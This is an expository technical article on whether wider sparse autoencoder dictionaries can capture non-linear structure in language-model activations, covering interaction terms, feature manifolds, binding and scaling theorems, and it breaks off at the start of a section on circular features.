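# Can larger sparse autoencoder dictionaries capture the non-linear structure of language model representations?

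## Sparse autoencoders and three meanings of "non-linear"

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts that a person can interpret. It is one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how a network computes its outputs. For each piece of text the model processes, the autoencoder rewrites the vector of numbers at some point inside the model, called its activations, as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) describes one entry that was active mostly on apostrophes. Removing it from the model's activations mainly lowered the score for "s" as the next piece of text.

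Dictionaries have grown quickly. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on a one-layer model. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reached 16 million entries on GPT-4. Dictionaries of every size reconstruct activations as a sum of directions, and there is evidence that such a sum describes some of the information in language models badly. Researchers disagree about whether adding entries can make up for this limitation or whether the method needs a different form.

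### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives each one a vector. This vector has 512 numbers in Pythia-70M, a small research model, and 1,024 in Pythia-410M. It then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each token's vector separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector they received, and this running total is the residual stream. An activation is the vector at a chosen point in the residual stream or inside a block.

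Single neurons are poor units for reading an activation because they tend to respond to unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues found one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) offered an explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A model may represent more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which they call superposition. In one experiment, they trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning usually absent, it stored extra ones in overlapping directions. The overlap causes interference, but this happens less often when the features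 rarely occur together.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved bounds on how many dimensions a layer needs to store $m$ features, of which at most $k$ are active at once. If a linear map has to read each feature back out, on the order of $k^2 \log m$ dimensions are enough, so for a fixed $k$ the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Linear read-out needs a number of dimensions roughly quadratic in $k$, whereas an unrestricted decoding algorithm can work with about $k \log(m/k)$. Adding a bias and an activation function to the read-out, as a basic sparse autoencoder does, barely raises the capacity. The geometry therefore doesn't rule out a very long list of features that no dictionary has yet found.

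### The linear representation hypothesis, weak and strong

The linear representation hypothesis adds to superposition the claim that features combine linearly. If features with strengths $z_1, z_2, \dots$ are present, the activation is $z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots$, where each $d_i$ is a fixed direction. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) formally states the conditions that there are far more directions than dimensions, that any two directions are nearly orthogonal, and that only a few strengths are non-zero. Only the step from features to activation has to be linear, and the features themselves can be complicated non-linear functions of the text, as Elhage and colleagues stress.

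They also point out that the answer depends on what counts as a feature. In a well-known study of a transformer trained on Othello moves, a non-linear probe could recover whether a square was black or white but linear probes could not, which looked like evidence against the hypothesis. In a comment published with *Toy Models of Superposition*, Neel Nanda recounts finding that the board state was represented linearly once the labels changed from "black" and "white" to "my colour" and "the opponent's colour". This is a good reason to be patient with apparent counterexamples. However, anyone who can add features without limit can make any set of activations look linear, so the hypothesis has content only if the features are reasonably few, or at least sparse and meaningful.

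Elhage and colleagues give an example of a truly non-linear code, which packs two numbers $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1 into a single number $t = (\lfloor Zx \rfloor + y)/Z$. With $Z = 10$, the values $x = 0.37$ and $y = 0.52$ give $t = 0.352$. The first decimal digit holds $x$ rounded down and the remaining digits hold $y$, so no direction corresponds to either number. Elhage and colleagues doubt that models use such codes widely.

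Lewis Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguishes two versions of the hypothesis that people often conflate. In the weak version, some or many of the features a network uses correspond to directions. In the strong version, all or the vast majority do, so an activation is a sparse sum of feature directions with nothing important left over. Smith, who worked on sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind, regards the weak version as well supported and the strong one as speculative. Both versions predict many linear features, so finding more of them cannot show whether the strong version is true. Smith also thinks that some of what a system "knows" may not correspond to any direction. If the chess program AlphaZero prefers a move because of a deep tree search, the reasons for that preference may not exist as a variable inside it.

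Sparse autoencoders can be useful even if the strong version is false. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) says that a faithful, sparse and interpretable decomposition would be worth having even if it missed some non-linearly represented computation. The strong version matters for the more ambitious goal of describing a model completely by making the dictionary large enough.

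### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Let $x$ be an activation with $d$ numbers. The autoencoder has $m$ latents, usually with $m$ much larger than $d$, and $m$ is its width. A latent is a unit of the autoencoder. It may or may not match a feature of the language model. The encoder computes a strength for every latent, and the decoder adds up the latents' directions in proportion to those strengths:

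$$f(x) = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a learned matrix, $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are learned offsets, $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. The function $\sigma$ comes in several forms. ReLU sets negative values to zero. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero. JumpReLU keeps a value only if it exceeds a learned threshold. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, write the training loss in a form that covers these variants:

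$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + S(f(x))$$

The term $S$ penalises activity. In the ReLU version it is usually a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the strengths, an L1 penalty. In the JumpReLU version it is $\lambda$ times the number of active latents. TopK needs no penalty because $k$ already fixes the number of active latents.

An L1 penalty makes latent activations too small, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose a single latent should have strength 1 and the penalty weight $\lambda$ is 1. Training then minimises $(1 - f)^2 + f$, where $f$ is the strength the autoencoder gives the latent. The minimum is at $f = 1/2$, so the autoencoder reconstructs half of what it should. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use this example to motivate a better encoder. Shrinkage also makes reconstruction error a less reliable sign of non-linear structure, since some of the error can come from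 the training penalty.

All the non-linearity in a sparse autoencoder is in the encoder, which determines which latents are active and how strongly. The decoder computes a weighted sum of the latents' directions $d_i$, so a latent active at strength 2 adds $2d_i$ to the reconstruction whatever else is active. If a combination of features contributes something beyond the sum of their separate contributions, the autoencoder can reproduce it only with a latent for that combination.

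A latent that responds only to a combination of features is easy to build. Suppose two features have strengths $a$ and $b$ that are either 0 or 1, and a linear map can read both from the activation. A latent that computes $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ is active only when both features are present, and its direction can represent whatever the pair adds beyond the two features' separate contributions. If the strengths can take intermediate values, the latent only approximates the product $ab$. At $a = b = 0.5$, for example, the latent gives 0, while the product is 0.25. A larger dictionary can therefore use extra latents to represent interactions, but it needs one for every combination that matters, and the number of possible pairs and triples grows much faster than the number of features.

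### How researchers measure a dictionary

Width is the simplest measure of dictionary size, but it can overstate how many latents are in use. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier dictionary of 34 million latents in which only 12 million were alive, counting a latent as dead if it had not activated in 10 million tokens. In their own dictionary of 16 million latents, 7% were dead.

L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the squared reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

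$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

Gao and colleagues call this ratio normalised mean squared error. Other work, such as *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), reports explained variance, which is one minus the FVU.

Neither L0 nor FVU means much alone. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark suite, includes a principal component analysis baseline that reconstructs activations perfectly but is not sparse, because its L0 is about equal to the model's full dimension. At the opposite extreme, Gao and colleagues describe an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token. It could also reconstruct perfectly, by holding a direction for every possible activation, but it would explain nothing. A lower FVU at the same L0 shows that extra latents fit the data better, but not that they match the model's features. *Are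 Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) therefore defines quality by the match with meaningful features instead of by the fit. On the synthetic data of *SynthSAEBench* (2026), autoencoders whose encoder picks latents one at a time explained the most variance but scored poorly on latent quality, while a nested design called Matryoshka scored best on quality but reconstructed poorly.

Cross-entropy recovered tests how much the reconstruction error harms the language model. Researchers replace the activation with its reconstruction, let the model carry on, and record its cross-entropy (its average loss when predicting the next token):

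$$1 - \frac{CE_{\text{SAE}} - CE_{\text{original}}}{CE_{\text{zero}} - CE_{\text{original}}}$$

$CE_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when zeros replace the activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and an autoencoder that always outputs zeros scores 0%. Gao and colleagues distrust the measure because zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good. Their largest GPT-4 dictionary scored 98.2%, but splicing it into GPT-4 raised the loss to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The compute figure is a better test of whether a dictionary captures nearly everything.

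Engels and colleagues use "nonlinear" in another sense. They fit the best linear map from the activation $x$ to the error $x - \hat{x}$, then call the part that the map predicts the linear error and the remainder the nonlinear error. The remainder could contain interaction terms, but it could also contain noise or mistakes by the encoder, so a large nonlinear error does not by itself show that features interact.

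### Three kinds of non-linear structure

An activation contains an interaction term when part of it depends on two or more features jointly, as in $z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + z_1 z_2 d_{12}$. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Starbucks", which a model might represent as "star" plus "coffee" plus something that neither contributes alone. A linear decoder can give Starbucks its own latent, which reconstructs the activation well but hides the link to the two parts. If it uses only the "star" and "coffee" latents, its reconstruction is the same for the company as for a text that mentions a star and a coffee. Koromilas and colleagues concede that a wide enough dictionary can reconstruct such compounds, but object that it no longer shows what the compounds consist of.

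However, a latent for a compound does not prove that an interaction term exists. Smith imagines a model that represents coloured shapes by adding one of three colours to one of three shapes, with no interaction. Six latents can describe these representations, with two active at a time. A larger dictionary might instead learn nine latents, one for each coloured shape, with only one active at a time. Both dictionaries reconstruct the representations perfectly, but the nine-latent version has the lower L0, so the pressure towards sparsity favours it. Finding an interaction therefore requires checking whether the compound's direction differs from every weighted sum of its parts' directions.

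A feature can also lie on a curve or surface, in which case it is called a feature manifold. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reported circular representations in Mistral and Llama, and days of the week are the standard example. If each day is a point on a circle, four latents pointing up, down, left and right can reconstruct every point exactly with at most two active, but none of them represents a particular day. Seven latents, one per day, are easier to label, but the labels don't show that the days form a circle.

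In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah separates the claim that features are one-dimensional from the claim that they behave linearly, meaning that they add together and that a stronger feature is a scaled-up version of a weaker one. A circular feature violates only the first claim, so it is still linear in the second sense. Olah thinks linear behaviour matters much more, because most interpretability methods could adapt to multi-dimensional features but would need rethinking if features did not add and scale.

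The remaining kind of non-linearity is in the computation between layers. Işık's lecture slides, *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Superposition* (2026), sketch an MLP that adds "plays basketball" to the residual stream when an activation contains both "Michael" and "Jordan". The activation is a sum of two features before the MLP and three after it. A dictionary could reconstruct both sums without error and still not show that "plays basketball" depended on the two names occurring together. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) looks for this kind of dependence by measuring how features interact inside MLP layers. It uses crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders that reconstruct several layers from one shared set of latents.

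So a dictionary can capture one kind of non-linearity and miss another. For example, it may reconstruct the weekday circle perfectly without revealing anything about how the model got from "Michael Jordan" to basketball.

### The rival answers

One answer is that larger dictionaries are enough, because current ones miss a long tail of rare features. Olah's evidence is that a dictionary of 13 million latents had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, while Anthropic's model Claude could answer questions about individual street intersections there. This suggests that the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary, some of which may be too rare ever to find.

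Another possibility is that a larger dictionary helps but the decoder has the wrong form. The decoder would then need interaction terms, as Koromilas and colleagues propose, or multi-dimensional units for features such as weekdays.

The most sceptical answer is that the linear picture does not fully describe the model, and Smith leans towards this view. Small recurrent networks trained to copy sequences do develop "onion-like" codes that a linear map cannot read, but these networks are very different from language models.

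These answers are hard to tell apart. If the dictionary is missing rare features, the error should keep falling as width grows at a fixed L0. But the error may also fall because the extra latents memorise combinations, in which case a larger dictionary would still leave the interactions unexplained.

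## How interaction terms grow with the number of features

A sparse autoencoder with a linear decoder needs a separate latent for each combination of features that adds something of its own to the activation. For $n$ features, the numbers of possible pairs and triples are

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{n(n-1)(n-2)}{6}$$

Doubling the number of features $n$ multiplies the number of pairs by about four and the number of triples by about eight. With 16,384 features, a typical dictionary width, there are 134,209,536 pairs and about 733 billion triples.

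Each pair of features adds a vector, so a decoder that treats every pair separately has to store one vector per pair. In GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, each activation vector has 768 numbers. Storing separate vectors for all pairs of 16,384 features would therefore take about 103 billion parameters, whereas an ordinary sparse autoencoder of that width has about 25 million. The table gives the same counts for the smallest and largest dictionaries that Bricken and colleagues trained.

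| Features | Pairs | Triples | Parameters for one 768-number vector per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 130,816 | 22 million | 100 million |
| 16,384 | 134,209,536 | 733 billion | 103 billion |
| 131,072 | 8.6 billion | 375 trillion | 6.6 trillion |

These figures are ceilings. Whether a dictionary needs anything like this many latents depends largely on how the language model stores the interactions.

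### When one extra latent is enough

The following argument is a derivation from the definitions of the encoder and decoder, not a published result. Suppose two features have directions $u$ and $v$ and non-negative strengths $a$ and $b$, and the model also adds their product along a direction $w$:

$$x = a\,u + b\,v + ab\,w$$

The activation is not linear in $a$ and $b$, but the decoder only has to be linear in the strengths of its latents, and one of those strengths can be $ab$. If $w$ is linearly independent of $u$ and $v$, there is a vector $p$ with $p \cdot u = 0$, $p \cdot v = 0$ and $p \cdot w = 1$, so $p \cdot x = ab$. A latent that reads the activation with $p$ and writes along $w$ captures the interaction exactly. The latent $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ could only approximate the product because it was computed from $a$ and $b$ alone. Here the language model has already computed the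 product, so the encoder can read it from the activation.

A linear decoder can therefore represent a single interaction, because the product behaves like one more feature. We could tell that it is a product only by comparing its strength with the strengths of the other two features.

This stops working when $w$ overlaps with $u$ and $v$. In the extreme case $w = u$, the activation becomes

$$x = a(1 + b)\,u + b\,v$$

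Two latents reconstruct this perfectly, so the reconstruction error does not reveal the interaction. But the latent for $u$ no longer measures $a$. When $a = 1$, its strength is 1 if $b = 0$ and 2 if $b = 1$. Recovering $a$ requires dividing this strength by $1$ plus the strength of the other latent, which no linear map can do.

Partial overlap causes a milder problem. If only a tenth of $w$'s length lies outside the plane of $u$ and $v$, the reading vector $p$ must be at least ten times as long as it would be for a perpendicular $w$ of the same length, and it can amplify noise and interference from other features by the same factor. Garg and colleagues prove something similar for features in general. Features with almost parallel directions can still be readable if each feature's reading vector is nearly orthogonal to the other features' directions. But if the reading vectors and feature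 directions all have lengths close to 1, the directions themselves must be nearly orthogonal.

With many features, the products also have to share dimensions. If 64 features are active on a token, they form 2,016 active pairs, but the activation has only 768 dimensions. A linear map cannot recover 2,016 unrelated strengths from 768 numbers, even if we know which pairs are active. The strengths are related, because they are all products of the same 64 numbers, but a linear decoder cannot use this relationship.

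Reconstruction may still be easy. If all the products lie in a space of $R$ dimensions, $2R$ latents (two per axis, pointing in opposite directions) can express any sum of them with at most $R$ active. This is how four latents reconstruct the circle of weekdays, and it has the same drawback, because none of the latents represents a particular pair.

### The sparsity budget

Widening a dictionary does not by itself raise L0. In a TopK autoencoder, for example, adding latents leaves $k$ where it was.

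For interactions, L0 (the number of active latents) is a tighter limit than width. If 64 features are active and every pair contributes along its own direction, an exact description takes 64 + 2,016 = 2,080 active latents. Triples would add another 41,664. An autoencoder with 64 active latents could cover at most ten features and all their pairs, which take 55 latents, because eleven features would take 66. Raising L0 to 2,080 is hardly a solution, because the supposedly sparse description would then have more non-zero numbers than the activation.

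A wider dictionary can use fewer active latents by assigning one latent to a group of features. A latent for four features at fixed strengths can include their six pairwise interactions in its direction. Sixteen of these latents cover 64 active features, but only 96 of the 2,016 pairs. There are also about 3 quadrillion possible groups of four. To include every pair, one latent would have to represent all 64 features, which approaches the useless limit of one latent per datapoint.

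How serious this is depends on how many pairs interact. If one active pair in a hundred interacts, 64 active features need about 20 extra latents, which a modest increase in L0 would cover. If half of the pairs interact, no sparse linear description is adequate.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, found a case where the limit on active latents did more harm than the lack of width. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two text embedding models, with 32 active latents in the smallest dictionaries and 128 in the largest. As width grew, the dictionaries first became worse at detecting the prefix "a", because latents for longer prefixes such as "ab" and "ap" took over its examples. Detection improved again at the largest widths. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest.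 This is only indirect evidence about interaction terms, because prefixes form a hierarchy and are not products of features. Still, comparing dictionaries of different widths at the same low number of active latents may measure the effect of that limit instead of width.

### How binding multiplies features

The pairs counted so far are unordered, but order matters in many relations. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, give the example of a duck perched on a capybara. A model that only adds a "duck" vector and a "capybara" vector represents this scene the same way as a scene with the capybara on top. To distinguish the two scenes, the model has to bind each animal to its position, and the method of binding determines how fast the number of directions grows.

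One method represents the ordered pair $(x, y)$ as $Ax + By$, where $A$ and $B$ are fixed matrices. A feature with direction $v_i$ then appears along $Av_i$ when it belongs to the first item and along $Bv_i$ when it belongs to the second. A dictionary would have two latents per feature, which Wattenberg and Viégas call echo features. With 16,384 features, there would be 32,768 latents for pairs and 49,152 for lists of three items. The number of latents grows linearly, and the number active for a pair is the sum of the numbers active for its two items.

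Multiplicative binding grows much faster. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, describes a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. In the string "aba", the letter "a" fills the first and third positions and "b" fills the second. Smolensky represents each filler and each role as a vector and binds them with the tensor product, which contains every product of a number from one vector with a number from the other. The string is the sum of its bindings:

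$$a \otimes r_1 + b \otimes r_2 + a \otimes r_3$$

If the role vectors are linearly independent, the fillers can be recovered exactly. But binding a filler of 768 numbers to a role of 768 numbers produces 589,824 numbers, and binding the result to another role multiplies the size again.

A language model's activations cannot grow in this way, so the model would have to compress the product back to its original size. Wattenberg and Viégas work out what this does to features. Let $x = \sum_i a_i v_i$ and $y = \sum_j b_j v_j$, and let $\pi$ be the linear map that compresses their outer product $xy^T$, which is the tensor product written as a matrix. Then

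$$\pi(xy^T) = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\, \pi(v_i v_j^T)$$

Under multiplicative binding, every ordered pair of features has its own direction, so $n$ features give $n^2$ possible directions, or about 268 million for 16,384 features. More directions are also active at once. If two items have eight active features each, representing the pair takes 64 latents, compared with 16 under additive binding.

It is unclear whether language models bind multiplicatively. Wattenberg and Viégas see an obvious parallel between additive binding and the output of an attention layer, but none for tensor products. The evidence they review is mixed. A study of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, was largely negative, while some recurrent networks seemed to develop tensor-like structure. Wattenberg and Viégas also note that Bricken and colleagues' dictionary had no latent for English prepositions in general,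 but had one for prepositions in scientific or statistical texts and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry. Multiplicative binding would produce latents like these, but so would the pressure towards sparsity, which favours latents for combinations even when the features don't interact.

### Why the real number may be far below quadratic

A pair of features needs its own latent only if the two occur together and the model uses the combination. How many pairs the first condition rules out depends on how common the features are. Suppose 16,384 features were equally common and independent, with 64 active on an average token. Each feature would be active on one token in 256 and each pair on one in 65,536. A typical pair would then occur about 15,000 times in a billion tokens, so the first condition would rule out hardly any pairs.

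Real features differ greatly in frequency. Two independent features that each occur once in a million tokens would occur together once in a trillion. A dictionary can therefore omit most pairs of rare features with almost no effect on average reconstruction error, but it would also omit combinations that matter when they occur. In Wattenberg and Viégas's example, "inspiring" and "architecture" may each be common enough for a dictionary to find, while "inspiring architecture" is too rare.

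The language model's size is another reason to expect fewer interactions. GPT-2 Small has about 124 million parameters, so it cannot have learned 103 billion unrelated numbers to describe its pairs. Whatever interactions it has must come from weights that many pairs share. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, also reports that for certain families of tasks on sparse yes-or-no features, a network of fixed depth that can compute every task needs more width than a layer that only stores the answers. A model may therefore have room in its activations for more products than it can compute.

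However, Wattenberg and Viégas cite work by Samuel Marks in which language models seem to compute the XOR of pairs of features, which is true when exactly one of the two is present. For features that are either 0 or 1, XOR equals $a + b - 2ab$, so a direction for XOR contains an interaction term, $-2ab$. If models did this for most pairs, the quadratic count would be realistic. Until someone measures how many pairs interact, the number of pairs is a poor guide to how many latents a dictionary needs.

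### Sharing factors between pairs

If the interactions have a shared structure, a decoder can describe them without listing the pairs. Designers of recommender systems faced the same problem with users and films, since most users have never rated most films. Rendle (2010), in *Factorization Machines*, gives each input feature $i$ a short vector $v_i$ of $R$ numbers and uses the dot product $v_i \cdot v_j$ as the interaction coefficient of $i$ and $j$. With feature strengths $f_i$, the total interaction is

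$$\sum_{i<j} (v_i \cdot v_j)\, f_i f_j$$

This still looks like a sum over all pairs. To avoid computing it that way, expand the squared length of the sum of the vectors $v_i f_i$:

$$\Big\lVert \sum_i v_i f_i \Big\rVert^2 = \sum_i \lVert v_i f_i \rVert^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} (v_i \cdot v_j)\, f_i f_j$$

The first term on the right comes from multiplying each vector by itself. Every other product appears twice, once as $(i, j)$ and once as $(j, i)$. Rearranging gives

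$$\sum_{i<j} (v_i \cdot v_j)\, f_i f_j = \frac{1}{2}\left[\Big\lVert \sum_i v_i f_i \Big\rVert^2 - \sum_i \lVert v_i f_i \rVert^2\right]$$

For example, if $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and $v_2 = (1, 1)$ have strengths 2 and 3, the left side is $1 \times 2 \times 3 = 6$. On the right side, the scaled vectors have squared lengths 4 and 18, and their sum, $(5, 3)$, has squared length 34, so the result is $(34 - 22)/2 = 6$.

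Computing the right side takes one pass over the active features instead of one over the pairs, and the number of parameters falls from $n(n-1)/2$ to $nR$. With 16,384 features and $R = 64$, it falls from 134 million to about a million.

An autoencoder has to output a vector, whereas the identity gives a single number. However, the same algebra works for each of the $R$ entries separately:

$$q = \frac{1}{2}\left[\Big(\sum_i v_i f_i\Big)^{\circ 2} - \sum_i (v_i f_i)^{\circ 2}\right]$$

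Here $\circ 2$ means squaring each entry, which *Neural Factorization Machines for Sparse Predictive Analytics* (2017) uses as a layer in a neural network. A matrix $C$ with $d$ rows and $R$ columns then maps $q$ to a vector that is added to the reconstruction. The whole interaction term has $nR + dR$ parameters. For $n = 16{,}384$, $d = 768$ and $R = 64$, this is about 1.1 million, roughly 94,000 times fewer than with one free vector per pair. In PolySAE, Koromilas and colleagues use fewer parameters by sharing one projection between the linear and interaction terms. Their formula for the number of extra parameters, $d^2 + d(R_2 + R_3) + 2$, gives about 690,000 at this size, with 64 factors each for pairs and triples.

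Sharing factors also helps a decoder learn about rare combinations from related ones. In Rendle's example, Alice has never rated Star Trek, so a model with an independent coefficient for every pair learns nothing about that pair. Bob has rated both Star Trek and Star Wars highly, which moves the two films' vectors closer together. The model can then estimate Alice's interaction with Star Trek from her rating of Star Wars. A factorised decoder could estimate the interaction for "inspiring architecture" from related combinations in the same way, but it may also predict interactions for pairs that have none.

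This saving restricts the interaction term to a space of at most $R$ dimensions, because everything it adds is a combination of the $R$ columns of $C$. With $R = 64$, the decoder has to fit the interactions of all 134 million pairs into 64 of the 768 dimensions. This is reasonable if many pairs interact in the same few ways, as they might if every plural noun combined its stem and ending in the same way. But if each brand name or idiom adds something unique, a low-rank term will miss most of it. A large enough $R$ removes the limit, but Rendle advises keeping $R$ small when data are sparse, because there is too little evidence to estimate complex interactions.

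### What the capacity and uniqueness theorems allow

A product with its own direction takes up room in the activation just as any other feature does. Garg and colleagues' capacity theorem therefore gives a rough idea of how many products could fit. With $m$ features and at most $k$ active, the lower bound on dimensions for linear read-out is of order

$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\, \log\frac{m}{k}$$

The construction that needs only order $k^2 \log m$ dimensions uses random directions. Once there are about $k^2 \log m / \varepsilon^2$ dimensions, any two of these directions overlap by less than $\varepsilon/k$, so the active features together disturb a reading by less than $\varepsilon$.

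If every pair of 16,384 features also has its own direction, the total number of directions $m$ rises to 134 million, but $\log m$ less than doubles. The number of active directions $k$ rises from 64 to 2,080, which multiplies $k^2$ by more than a thousand. Most of the added demand for dimensions therefore comes from how many directions are active at once, rather than from how many interactions are possible.

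The theorem covers the worst case, in which any set of $k$ features can occur and their interference can all point the same way. It does not apply exactly here, because products occur only together with the features they come from, but a calculation for the typical case leads to the same conclusion. With random directions in 768 dimensions and all strengths equal to 1, interference from 63 other active features has a typical size of $\sqrt{63/768}$, or about 0.29. Adding the 2,016 pairwise products of the 64 active features brings the number of interfering terms to 2,079 and the typical interference to about 1.6, which is larger than the strength being read. A model with 64 active features therefore could not give all their products full strength and still read them linearly.

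A non-linear decoder can do better than a linear one. Shi and colleagues describe how a single number can store two sparse features if one raises it and the other lowers it. As the features become rarer, a ReLU read-out recovers both almost perfectly, while any linear read-out leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. A sparse autoencoder has a ReLU or similar function in its encoder, so it gets this benefit for features that rarely occur together, but interacting features have to occur together.

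A dictionary with room for all the features may still not find them, since several dictionaries might describe the same activations. Peng and colleagues prove a uniqueness theorem that lets both the number of latents and the number active at once vary. Suppose a dictionary of $M$ directions describes every activation exactly with at most $K$ active. Another exact dictionary cannot use fewer than $K$ active latents, and if it has fewer than $M$ latents in total, it must use at least $2K$ active latents on some inputs. The theorem assumes that, in both dictionaries, two sparse combinations of latents give nearly the same activation only if their strengths are nearly the same.

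The theorem requires every set of $K$ features to occur without other features, at strengths that vary enough that the inputs don't fit into a few lower-dimensional spaces. Smith's coloured shapes fail this condition because each shape has exactly one colour and all the strengths are fixed, so a dictionary with one latent per coloured shape can compete there. If the strengths of colour and shape varied independently, the versions of a red square would span a plane, and one latent could not reproduce them all because it has only one direction.

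Products also fail the condition, because the latent for $ab$ is never active without the latents for $a$ and $b$, so many of the required sets never occur. Peng and colleagues extend a related result to hierarchies in which a child feature appears only with its parent, but a product has two parents, which completely determine its strength. Their uniqueness theorem therefore does not guarantee that a dictionary will separate interactions from the features that produce them.

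A related result, the recovery principle, covers dictionaries with fewer latents than there are features. With a suitable limit on active latents, a dictionary of $m$ latents recovers the most common features first. It is guaranteed to recover any feature whose frequency exceeds, by a constant factor, the total frequency of all features beyond the $m$ most common. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $1/i^2$, the number of guaranteed features grows only as $\sqrt{m}$, although simulations recovered many more.

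This is encouraging for larger dictionaries as long as the missing features are rare. But the summed frequency is also the average number of missing features active per token. If hundreds of missing products are active on each token, the sum is in the hundreds. No feature's frequency can exceed 1, so the guarantee then covers no features. Small dictionaries may instead learn what Peng and colleagues call molecules, latents whose directions mix several features. One latent in a dictionary of 4,096 responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, which the dictionary of 131,072 represented with separate latents.

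### Recovering features that mix non-linearly

Sparse autoencoders can fail to recover features even when the features are mixed linearly. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified autoencoder that has no offsets, uses the same weights for encoding and decoding, and trains only on reconstruction. In one example, three features with strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 share two dimensions. The second and third point in opposite directions and mostly cancel, so the autoencoder recovers strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The analysis allows any width at or above the true number of features, so adding latents does not recover what the cancellation removed.

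Cui and colleagues prove full recovery only in the limit of extreme sparsity, where almost no input has more than one active feature, so their result does not help with interactions, which need at least two. Ordinary autoencoders have offsets and separate encoder weights, so they may do better than the simplified one in the theorem, but the theorem is no reason to expect them to recover products.

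When features mix non-linearly, the data may not determine what the features are. For example, the activation $a(1 + b)\,u + b\,v$ could come from two interacting features with strengths $a$ and $b$, or from two features with strengths $c = a(1 + b)$ and $b$ that add to give $c\,u + b\,v$. Both descriptions give the same activations, so more data or a wider dictionary cannot distinguish them. Choosing between them requires something more, such as an assumption that features are independent or evidence about which quantity the model uses later.

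Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, ask what can be recovered if the activations are $x = g(z)$, where $z$ are hidden variables and $g$ is an unknown smooth function. They assume that $g$ is invertible and curved enough to reveal its structure, and they look for the solution in which the fewest hidden variables affect each observed one. Without further assumptions they cannot identify every hidden variable, but for any two sets of observed variables they can distinguish the hidden variables that affect both from those that affect only one. They can also recover which hidden variables affect which observed ones, up to a relabeling of the hidden variables.

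Fully recovering each hidden variable, up to relabelling and possibly non-linear rescaling, requires a condition that Zheng and colleagues call sufficient diversity. Roughly, the hidden variables must differ enough in which observed variables they affect that comparing sets of observed variables isolates each hidden one. In their synthetic tests, recovery was good when this condition held and poor when every hidden variable affected every observed one.

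In language model activations, a feature's direction usually has non-zero entries in most of the 768 dimensions. Every dimension therefore depends on almost every feature, and comparing dimensions does little to isolate individual features. Superposition breaks other assumptions of the theorem. No smooth invertible function can fit 16,384 independently varying features into 768 dimensions. Zheng and colleagues also require the hidden variables to have positive probability density everywhere, which excludes features that are exactly zero on most tokens.

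## What scaling theory predicts for curved and multi-dimensional features

Interaction terms are hard for a dictionary to cover because there are so many of them. With feature manifolds, whose values trace curves or surfaces, the problem is instead that a single manifold can occupy thousands of latents. When it does, widening the dictionary lowers the error without finding many new features. Whether this happens in practice depends on the shape of the manifolds and on how common the remaining features are.

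### Circles in language models

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al.) looks for irreducible features, which no rotation or shift can separate into statistically independent parts or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude are reducible to two features if they vary independently, and a set of dog breeds is reducible if only one breed is present at a time. A circle is irreducible because each coordinate limits the possible values of the other and both are usually non-zero.

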